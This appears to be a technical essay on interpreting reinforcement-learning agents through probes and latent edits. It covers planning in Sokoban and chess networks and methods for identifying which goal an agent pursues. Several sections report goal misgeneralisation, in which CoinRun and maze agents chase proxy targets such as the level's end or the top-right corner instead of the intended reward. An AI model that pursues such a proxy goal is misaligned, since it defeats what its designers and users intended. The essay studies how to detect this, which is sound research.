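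Planting pathways would again provide the ground truth, but the threshold depends on the agent. In a trained DreamerV3, the planted units only need to stay off in states inferred from real images, because the actor receives no other states. In a planner, they must also stay off throughout ordinary imagined rollouts, or drift alone will switch them on.

The discrete code z poses a further difficulty because each of its entries is always 0 or 1, so an abnormal code usually combines values that are individually normal. In the language models, clamping detected this kind of abnormality least reliably.

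## Can edits show that an agent acts on an internal plan?

An edit that works through an agent's normal mechanism may show only that the agent responds to something it represents, such as a box. The claim that the agent acts on a plan is stronger. An agent that turns left because of a box on the right may have worked out where each branch leads, or it may have learned a rule that links boxes to left turns.

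In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. An agent could meet these conditions without a separate world model, so Bush and colleagues applied them to an agent that has none and edited what they took to be its plan.

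### A map of future moves

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates all the layers three times before each move, in steps called ticks. Training rewarded the agent for solving levels and did not include predicting the next board. After 250 million moves of training, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels.

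Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both probes could also output "never". Each probe took only the 32 numbers for its own square as input and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute a route by itself.

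The researchers scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of cases it detects, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. Across the four directions and three layers, the scores were 0.72 to 0.84 for the agent's steps and 0.80 to 0.93 for pushes. Probes trained on the raw board scored at most 0.43, even when their input included the eight surrounding squares.

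The readings for all the squares form a map of arrows that usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets. The map does not show when the agent will make each move. Bush and colleagues tried to read the agent's action one to ten moves ahead from a layer's whole memory, but their probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. They conclude that the agent does not store its plan as an ordered list of moves.

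Accurate probes alone are weak evidence of planning, since an agent with fixed habits would be predictable too.

### Signs of search and evaluation

The researchers decoded the map tick by tick. The arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, often along several routes at once. In some levels, the first route led through a corridor that the agent could not use, and a longer route replaced it a few ticks later. In others, two boxes were at first heading for the same target, then one was redirected. Although these changes look like evaluations, they are selected examples from handmade levels and do not show why the network redrew the routes.

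A more systematic test used levels with one box and target at the end of a corridor and another box and target side by side at its entrance. Pushing the second box onto the nearer target earned an immediate reward but blocked the corridor, which made the level unsolvable. The researchers forced the agent to stand still for up to five steps before its first move, which gave it more ticks to compute. With corridors 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. It needed two extra steps to do this with corridors of 10 squares and three with corridors of 14. A search that works back from the far end would need more time for longer corridors, whereas a learned rule about corridor entrances should need the same time for any length.

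### Steering the agent onto a longer route

If the agent follows the arrows as a plan, changing them should change its route. Bush and colleagues changed the arrows with probe-direction edits, which add the probe's vector for an answer such as "left" or "never" to the 32 numbers for a square.

The researchers built two sets of 200 levels, each by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In the first set, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and without an edit it took the short one. The researchers added the "never step here" vector to every square of the short path and a direction vector to the first square of the long path. In the second set, three boxes were next to targets, and the fourth could reach its target by a short or a long route. The researchers added the "never push a box off here" vector along the short route and a direction vector to the box's starting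 square. They repeated the "never" edits at every step, and the direction edit until the agent had followed it.

An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the longer route. As a control, the researchers used random vectors of similar length. They edited one layer at a time, and averaged the success rates over five sets of vectors:

| Layer | Walking, probe vectors | Walking, random | Pushing, probe vectors | Pushing, random |
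|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most cases, and their results varied widely. For walking, the standard deviation across the five sets was 33 to 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked far more often than others. Random vectors may work because disturbing every square of the short path can make the agent avoid it, whatever the disturbance represents. The pushing result at layer 3 is the clearest, because random vectors almost never produced it. Adding the real vectors to squares on neither route would have been a useful further control.

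The edits worked best at moderate strength. Weak edits changed too little, and Bush and colleagues attribute the failures of very strong edits to memory states unlike those in training. When they left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction vectors, success fell much more for walking than for pushing. The agent's walking route therefore seems to depend more on which squares it has ruled out than its pushing route does.

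The method also worked on other networks, including one with a single recurrent layer, one with nine layers and a single tick per move, and one with no recurrence. In the nine-layer network, edits to the pushing route were much more successful at layer 6 than at layer 8, although probes decoded the route slightly better at layer 8. The layer where a plan is easiest to decode may therefore not be the best place to edit it.

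### A plan, or a cue for the next move?

A simpler explanation of the steering results is that the agent has no plan and might take the long path by following local cues. The direction vector on the first square of that path could make the agent step there, and the "never" vectors could keep it from turning back. However, in the examples that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded map after four steps also showed arrows on later parts of the long path, where they had added no direction vectors. This suggests that the network completed the plan by itself, but the success rates do not measure whether it did.

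Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain in more detail how a DRC agent turns its plan into a move. They trained their own agent on 10 by 10 boards for 2 billion steps. They inspected each of the 96 channels in its memory instead of fitting probes. Each channel holds one number per square of the board. They found 59 path channels, most of which were easy to label. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right if one reaches that square. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over.

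Eight other channels represent only the next action. Four mark it at the agent's own square, and four copy it across the whole board for the output layers to read. To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels in 10,000 situations and counted how often the agent took a different action that they had chosen:

| What they edited | Agent took the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
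| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for boxes | 82.5% |
| Probe direction for the agent | 20.7% |

The channels that hold no plan scored highest. So even if editing part of the agent often changes its next action, that is no evidence that the part represents anything beyond that action. The channels for the agent's own path scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included many situations where it was.

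Erasing the channels' memory gives better evidence that the path channels matter over longer periods. Taufeeque and colleagues set a group of channels to zero at each step and let the network recompute them from the current board and the remaining channels. This removed what the channels had carried over from earlier steps, but not what the network could work out immediately. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent when they erased the 59 path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they erased the other 37. When they erased only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, it fell by 41.3 per cent. The agent therefore relies on information about its route that it stored earlier, but a removal test cannot show that it would follow a different route if someone wrote one in.

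### Edits to a distant step

To check that an edit isn't just changing a cue for the next move, a researcher can edit a later step of the plan and leave the present step unchanged. Suppose an agent at a fork can reach a reward in six steps by going left or eight by going right, and the left route passes through an open door four squares down. The researcher changes only the agent's record of that door, from open to closed. An agent that plans should turn right at once, while one that follows local cues should still go left and turn back only at the door. As a control, the researcher can make the same edit to the record of a door on neither route, which should not change the agent's choice.

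Bush and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 200 levels with blocked corridors like those described above. Without extra time to compute, the agent solved none of them, because it always pushed the nearer box into the entrance. They added one vector to the entrance square, representing the agent's later step into the corridor. If the network uses its plan, this should make the agent less likely to block the entrance now. When they made the edit at layer 2, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way and solved the level.

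The edit probably did not work by cueing the agent's next move, for two reasons. In the level that the researchers illustrate, the added vector represents a step up into the corridor, but the push that the agent then made, which solves the level, was to the right. The researchers also tried adding the correct push directly at the box's own square. At layer 3, this worked much better than the other edit, but at layer 2 it did no better than random vectors. If layer 2 only passed on cues for the next push, the direct edit should have worked there too. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks its plans for conflicts at layer 2 or just after it.

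However, the entrance is next to the box, so the edited step is only a few moves away. The researchers also repeated the edit at every tick until the box moved. A single edit near the far end of a long corridor would be a harder test.

Taufeeque and colleagues edited a more distant step, though only in one handmade level. A box could reach its target by a path of 13 squares on the left or 7 on the right. They wrote both paths into the network's starting memory but left out the last two squares of each. The network filled in both gaps and chose the longer path. When they left out three squares on the left and two on the right, it chose the shorter path. This one-square difference near the target changed the direction in which the network planned to push the box at the start.

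This result also suggests that the path channels do not represent length, even though shorter paths scored higher in training, where the agent lost 0.1 points per step. Arrows grow one square at a time, so the shorter path usually connects first and then suppresses the others. When the researchers wrote in most of both paths, they removed this head start, and the preference for the shorter path disappeared. Saying that the agent "chose this route because it was shorter" would therefore describe its usual behaviour correctly, but not the comparison that the network makes.

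### Making the agent replan around an obstacle

Blocking an agent's route is another way to tell a plan from a cue, because a planner should look for a new route. In some levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall after the first move, across the route the agent was about to use. In their examples, the decoded arrows soon formed a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in some levels but not in others. These tests change the level rather than the agent's memory, so they show that the plan responds to walls but not how it does so.

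Taufeeque and colleagues traced the mechanism to certain weights, which they call plan extension kernels, that copy an arrow from one square to the next in the direction it points. A wall produces a negative value in the path channels, and the same kernels carry that value back along the route. This weakens the arrows that led to the dead end, so an alternative can take over at the last junction.

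They tested this by replacing the negative value at a wall with a positive one of the same size. In one large level, the planned route then ran through the wall, and the network did not find the correct path. They repeated the edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. Negative values have other uses in the short-term channels, such as selecting between two competing directions, and they think this explains the lower figure.

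This is the best evidence for the second of the three conditions, evaluation. The network drops a route because it represents part of it as blocked, and keeps the route when an edit removes that representation. But the larger test measured changes in the plan, not in the agent's moves. To connect the two, a researcher could edit the network to represent an open square far along the route as blocked, then check whether the agent sets off in another direction.

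The network's structure also suggests a timing test. Each layer passes information only to neighbouring squares, apart from a shortcut that spreads a summary over the whole board. If an edit works by altering the route step by step, it should therefore take more ticks to change the agent's action when it is far from the agent than when it is nearby. An edit that acts as a cue and bypasses the plan could work equally fast from any distance.

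The agent's behavior after the first changed action also helps show whether an edit changed its plan. An edit to the next-action channels at one step should produce one odd move, after which the agent returns to its old route if it can. If an edit changes the plan, the agent should stay on the new route without further edits. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits, so their results cannot show this difference.

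Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the agent decides to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more training runs, but all of them used the same architecture and game. A grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well, and a network without one may plan differently or not at all.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

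Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they studied the network alone, which proposes a move without searching. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the version they used as a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, which keeps a separate internal representation for each of the 64 squares.

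Jenner and colleagues chose chess puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, then copied the network's internal values from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. Copying the values at the target square of the third move, the player's next move after the opponent's reply, greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct first move. Copying the values at most other squares had a much smaller effect, except at the first move's target and the square that differed between the two positions. Jenner and colleagues could not explain why the squares of the opponent's reply mattered less.

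This edit to information about a later move changes the present one, so it passes part of the test for a plan. But it only damaged the correct choice. The researchers did not write in a different third move and check that the first move changed to suit it. A square can also matter for reasons other than the future move, such as a valuable piece standing there. However, the researchers did find attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, that carry information from the third move's target square to the first's. Information would have to flow in that direction if the later move helped to choose the earlier one.

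A later paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), repeated these tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A network can therefore have a working look-ahead mechanism and still choose a move for another reason, so evidence that it plans in general does not explain any one move. To explain a particular move, a researcher still has to edit the plan in that position and see whether the move changes.

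### Agents with an explicit world model

PlaNet is designed to choose actions by comparing predicted futures, which makes it easy to rule out the possibility that an edit only cues the next move. A researcher can change the reward predicted for the last imagined step without changing the current latent state. If the first action changes, the predicted future must be the cause, because nothing else is different.

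DreamerV3 does not compare futures when it acts, but the Sokoban results show that an agent can learn to plan without a built-in planner. Dreamer's memory is a less likely place to find a plan than the DRC agent's, because it is trained to predict images and rewards rather than to choose actions. A plan could instead form across the actor's layers. Bush and colleagues found signs of this in their non-recurrent network, where the decoded routes for boxes improved up to about the tenth of 24 blocks. Researchers looking for a plan in Dreamer should therefore probe and edit the actor's layers as well as h and z.

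A world-model agent can also succeed without accurate predictions. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards in simple control tasks despite the prediction errors measured by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider. They suggest that the policy and value networks may hold their own predictive information, which compensates for errors in the world model. LeWM chooses its actions only by planning with its model, so it cannot compensate in this way, and its predictions were not accurate enough for it to do well. These experiments did not edit any plans. For TD-MPC2, which both plans and has a learned policy, the natural next step would be to change a predicted reward several steps ahead and see how often the first action changes. If the action rarely changed, even after large changes to the reward, the agent's success would depend little on that part of its plan.

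## Can edits show which goal an agent is pursuing?

An agent that plans a route to the top-right corner of a maze may be heading for the corner or for the cheese that was always there during training. Its plan is the same either way, so to tell which goal it has, a researcher needs situations where the two goals lead to different actions.

### Goals that coincide in training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward. When the researchers put coins in random places, the agent generally ignored them and ran to the end of the level. A maze agent trained with cheese in the top-right corner likewise went to that corner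 when the cheese was elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent still acts competently in a new situation but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one. If the agent died or got stuck, that would be a capability failure instead.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues formally that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, training for one can produce an agent that pursues the other. More training of the same kind cannot solve this problem, but more varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

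### When the maze agent goes to the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. It receives an image of the whole maze at each step and has no memory or world model. In training, the cheese was placed randomly within the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so reaching the corner did not guarantee a reward.

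The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 new mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the maze had a decision square, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of these. A logistic regression then predicted whether it would do so from three distances:

| Distances used | Accuracy |
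|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was longer. Mini and colleagues emphasise the last, the straight-line distance. An agent that wanted the shortest route would count steps, so a separate effect of straight-line distance suggests that seeing cheese nearby draws the agent towards it. The evidence is thin, since leaving that distance out lowers prediction accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Across 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, its coefficient was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

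Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The regression supports the claim that the network's choice depends on the situation, but an agent with a single goal that weighed closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner could produce the same pattern.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected them and found 11 with positive values at the location of the cheese. They replaced these channels' values with values from another maze. In 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square 40 per cent of the time when the other maze's cheese was in a different place, and 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place.

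A second test is less favourable. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese-tracking | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Randomly chosen | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The 11 channels probably carry information about the maze besides the cheese's location, because the first figure is 70 per cent of the second. If they carried only the cheese's location, the first figure should be close to zero. Moving the cheese also matters most at the few squares where the agent has to choose, so averaging over all squares dilutes its effect.

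### Where the edits could send the agent

Mini and colleagues then wrote in a cheese location by hand. They set one number in channel 55, at the grid position for a chosen square, to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers in the layer unchanged. In their examples, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went towards the chosen square.

To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and scored how directly the agent would go there:

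```
score = ( π(a_1 | s_1) × π(a_2 | s_2) × … × π(a_n | s_n) )^(1/n)
```

The actions a_1 to a_n are the moves along the shortest path to the target, so the score is a typical probability per move. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. The success rate for a whole path would be lower. If every move had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only 2.6 per cent of the time.

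Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits worked less well the further the target was from the path between the agent's starting point and the top-right corner. When the researchers copied channel values from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a blog post on the same experiments, describes the single-number edit as reliable for targets in the upper right and less reliable elsewhere.

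The researchers also tried edits that did not specify a target. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's values for a maze without cheese from its values for the same maze with cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. They made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version whose open path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. In one example, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

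Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The edits support that description for the cheese's location, which several channels encode and a researcher can partly overwrite. It is less clear whether the edits changed a goal.

### Later studies

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up on a network trained with the same cheese region, describes channels in the last convolutional layer that indicate which way to move. These channels point to the cheese when it is in the training region, but often point to the top right when it is outside. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) also reports a maze agent that keeps moving to the top right, even with no explicit goal there.

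In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's choices outside training are consistent enough to count as preferences. They trained 108 maze agents to reach one coloured shape, or to reach one in a first stage of training and another in a second. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They fitted a score to every object for each agent and predicted that the agent would reach the higher-scoring object more often. This was correct for 89.73 per cent of pairs not used to fit the scores. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, so an agent may pursue something that its latest training never rewarded.

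None of these agents has a world model, and no one seems to have published a test of this kind on an agent that has one. The maze results therefore show how such a test could work, but not what it would find in Dreamer or PlaNet.

### A two-by-two test for cheese and corner

Suppose a Dreamer-style agent learned to solve mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner. It now stands at a fork with both the cheese and the corner to the left. A researcher lists the features that could be its goal, here the cheese and the corner, then edits the latent state so that one of them lies to the right.

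To find the cheese edit, the researcher runs a twin maze with the cheese moved to the right-hand branch. The corner itself can't move, but a second twin can have a different opening near it, so that the route to the corner goes right while the route to the cheese stays the same. The researcher then swaps in only the part of the latent state that changes in each twin, checking with probes that the record of the other feature stays the same. The two goals then predict these turns:

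| | Corner to the left | Corner to the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese to the left** | Cheese goal: left; corner goal: left | Cheese goal: left; corner goal: right |
| **Cheese to the right** | Cheese goal: right; corner goal: left | Cheese goal: right; corner goal: right |

In training, the cheese and the corner were always on the same side, so both goals predict the same turn. The two cells with the cheese and the corner on opposite sides distinguish the goals. The cell with both on the right is a useful check, because an agent that turns left there either has a habit of turning left or did not register the edits.

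An agent may also respond to both features. Suppose an imaginary agent turns right with these probabilities:

| | Corner to the left | Corner to the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese to the left** | 5% | 27% |
| **Cheese to the right** | 73% | 95% |

Moving the cheese adds about 4 to the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), wherever the corner is, and moving the corner adds about 2 wherever the cheese is. A single preference that gives the cheese twice the weight of the corner explains this agent, but neither goal alone does. Brown and Young's scores work the same way, since the difference between two scores gives the log odds of choosing one object over the other.

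The researcher can check Mini and colleagues' claim about context by repeating the test with the cheese at different distances. If the number of steps stays the same and only the straight-line distance changes, a larger effect for nearby cheese would be much better evidence that seeing the cheese nearby matters than the regression is.

The cells that separate the goals are also the ones the agent never encountered in training. A world model that has only seen cheese in the corner may fail to represent it anywhere else. The agent would then walk past the cheese because its latent state does not represent it, and this would look like a preference for the corner. Before editing anything, the researcher should therefore show the model real cheese in the right-hand branch and check that a probe can find it in the latent state.

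### Candidates missing from the list

The test can only compare the goals on the researcher's list. In CoinRun, "head right" and "head for the wall at the end" both explain why the agent runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by letting the agent walk through the end wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the wall was not its goal.

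Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem (89 per cent of 102 cases), apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that over 1,000 agents trained in a simpler version of the maze had learned to detect the object through one colour channel of the image. A test with only "yellow" and "line" as candidate goals would therefore have favoured "yellow", which is only roughly right. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change its preferences, so the result might not hold for another agent trained in the same way.

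### Changing a belief or changing a goal

When the maze agent goes to the square marked in channel 55, the simplest explanation is that the edit changed where the network represents the cheese. The agent still heads for cheese, but in the wrong place. Such an edit changes a belief, in the loose sense of what the agent represents as true, but not the goal.

Belief edits can still reveal a goal, and the two-by-two test uses only belief edits. If the agent's turn follows the represented cheese while everything else stays fixed, the cheese matters to its choice. Observing behaviour alone gives much weaker evidence. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a world model and a goal. An agent that goes left may be seeking cheese that it represents on the left, or avoiding cheese that it represents on the right. *General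 agents contain world models* (2025) notes that a classic theorem by Savage can assign a unique set of beliefs and a unique utility function to an agent's behaviour, but that the method may do the same for an agent that acts at random. A latent edit lets the researcher set the belief directly instead of inferring both the belief and the goal from the same behaviour.

A goal edit should change what the agent does about the cheese without changing its record of where the cheese is, and it should work wherever the cheese is. The cheese vector fails the second requirement, because Mini and colleagues could transfer it to another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector also usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. They suggest that the top-right vector raises the "priority" of reaching the corner, which would make it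 a goal edit. But they computed it from a maze with a longer open path towards the corner, so it may instead make the network represent such a path.

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes an edit even easier to mistake for a change of goal. Its agent played Heist, a maze game in which the player must collect blue, green and red keys in that order. In a test maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer sent it to the green key 94 per cent of the time.

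However, that layer normally holds strongly negative values over the areas the agent still has to visit, and these values rise towards zero as the agent collects each object. Adding a constant therefore makes the layer look as it does later in the game. The agent may have gone to the green key because the edited layer indicated that it already had the blue one. According to the thesis summary, the edit produces unfamiliar internal values and may not work through the network's usual pathway.

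World models make it easier to tell goal edits from belief edits. After a goal edit, the decoder and probes should still place the cheese where it was, and the model should still predict that the agent will reach it by turning left. If these checks hold but the agent now turns right, the edit has probably changed how it responds to the cheese. If the predicted cheese has moved or vanished, the edit changed a belief. In a planner such as PlaNet, researchers can also lower the predicted reward for reaching the cheese without changing the predicted states.

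### When goal and location share a representation

If the cheese was always in the corner, a world model may store one location for both. Any edit that moves the cheese would then move the corner too, making the two-by-two test impossible.

The evidence on whether agents represent different goals separately is mixed. In the maze network, the cheese vector and the top-right vector could act together without cancelling out, which suggests they affect at least partly different information. In the Heist agent, the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, at different levels. As the agent walked towards each object, the channels' average values rose and fell almost in parallel, with mean correlations of 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another.

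The best approach is to look for the two subspaces in mazes where the cheese and the corner vary independently. The researcher would run the trained model on these mazes without updating its weights, since further training could change its goal. If editing one location still changes the probe's reading of the other, the researcher should not report a result for either goal. They can still edit the shared target to check that the agent follows it, then test in new mazes whether the cheese or the corner determines the target. The second test changes the maze, so it can show what sets the target but not how the network computes it.

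### A goal in the actor's weights

Dreamer trains its actor for one fixed reward, so the latent state doesn't have to encode the agent's goal. It can encode that the cheese is on the left and the corner is on the right, and the actor's weights can determine which one the agent approaches. A search for the goal in h and z may then find nothing, even though the agent clearly has one.

The two-by-two test still works in this case because it treats the goal as a pattern in the actor's choices, wherever the network stores that goal. To show that the pattern comes from the actor's weights, a researcher could train two actors on the same frozen world model, one rewarded for reaching the cheese and the other for reaching the corner. The same edit to the same latent state should then turn the two actors in different directions.

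Reading the goal from the critic instead would be risky. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave much higher values at the end of the level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the end wall, but the actor carried on through the wall. Although the critic had helped to train the actor, the two had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The same could happen in Dreamer, so a high value from the critic for the cheese does not show that the actor seeks it.

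Some agents keep the goal separate from the latent state. *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (2024) describes GC-Dreamer, whose actor π(a | s, g) receives both a latent state s and a goal g. A researcher can change either one while the other stays fixed, so this agent would be a good one for trying the test. If the commanded goal is the cheese, editing the cheese's location should redirect the agent, and changing the command should stop it from responding to the cheese. But g is only an instruction, and the agent might have learned to go to the corner whenever the command is "cheese". The researcher would need the two-by-two test to find out.

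## What can be learnt by changing the environment instead of the latent state?

Researchers can often find out what an agent responds to by changing its environment instead of its latent state. For example, when they moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent ran past it. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) turns such tests into a procedure that works for any agent in a simulator, whatever its architecture.

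### Building a causal model from outside

The researcher first watches the trained agent in a few test environments and guesses what determines its behaviour. The researcher then chooses variables that describe a whole run, such as where the reward was and which way the agent went, and draws a graph of which variables might influence which. Next, the researcher sets one variable in the simulator, lets the agent act, records the result, and repeats this until they have enough runs to estimate the probabilities in the graph. The researcher can use the finished model to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals, and can check the answers with further runs.

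Déletang and colleagues write the agent and its environment as one set of equations, with ω for the random seed:

```
world         w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, ω)
observation   o_t = O(w_t, ω)
memory        m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, ω)
action        a_t = A(m_t, ω)
```

With a fixed seed the run is deterministic, so the researcher can rewind to any step, change one thing and compare the two branches. Changing the environment replaces its state w_t, which affects the action only through the observation and the memory m_t, whereas a latent edit replaces m_t directly. Déletang and colleagues note that their simulator allows both kinds of intervention, but they changed only the environment and the agent's behaviour.

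### The pill or the floor?

In one experiment, an agent walks down a T-shaped maze to collect a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type always indicated which side the pill was on, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side. Both collect the pill almost every time in the mazes that agent A trained on, but this doesn't show whether they head for the pill itself or use the floor type to choose an arm.

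The researchers started from mazes with the usual pairing, then at random switched the pill to the other arm or left it alone. They did the same with the floor. They estimated these probabilities from 1,000 runs:

| Situation | Agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, nothing changed | Left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right, nothing changed | Right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
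| Pill set to the left | Left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Pill set to the right | Right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Floor set to grass | Left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Floor set to sand | Right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

The first and third rows differ because of how they treat the floor. In unchanged mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the first row includes any effect of that floor. For the third row, the researchers averaged over the floors according to how often each occurs overall:

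```
P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) × P(floor f)
```

Each floor occurs about half the time. An agent that follows the floor goes left on one and right on the other, wherever the pill is, which gives a probability near 0.5.

The table also gives the size of each effect. With the pill set to the right, agent A goes left with probability 1 − 0.473, or 0.527, so moving the pill to the left raises this by less than 1 percentage point. Changing the floor shifts it by 98 points. For agent B, the pill shifts the probability by 99 points and the floor by about 1. Déletang and colleagues conclude that agent A learned to rely on the floor, and that no amount of watching it in unchanged mazes would have shown this. (Their description of the training mazes pairs sand with the left, while their results pair grass with the left, so one of the two must have the labels reversed.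 The conclusion is the same either way.)

The method depends on the researcher suspecting the right variable. Moving only the pill would have shown that agent A ignores it, but not what the agent follows instead. The floor was easy to spot in this maze, but Déletang and colleagues do not expect the relevant variable to be so easy to spot in general.

### Where the agent keeps its memory

Changing the environment can also show whether a piece of information is stored inside the agent. In a second maze, a patch of grass or sand at the start tells the agent which arm holds the reward, and the agent can see only the squares next to it. Déletang and colleagues tested one agent with a recurrent memory and one without. Both went to the correct arm in at least 97 per cent of ordinary runs. The agent without a memory could do this by walking along the left wall after one cue and the right wall after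 the other, so its position recorded which cue it had seen.

When each agent was near the end of the corridor, the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall. The agent with a memory still reached the correct arm with probability 0.996 after either cue. For the other agent, the probability fell to 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand. This test is useful before a latent edit because, if an agent remembers a box only by keeping to one side of the corridor, it has no separate record of the box to erase.

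### Counterfactuals without a rerun

With full access to the simulator, a researcher can answer a counterfactual question by restoring the run, changing one thing and letting it continue. Déletang and colleagues also considered the case where the researcher has only a single recording of an unknown agent. In their example, the agent went through the one open gate into a room with a red pill and a green pill, and took the red one. The question is whether it would have taken the red pill if the other gate had been open.

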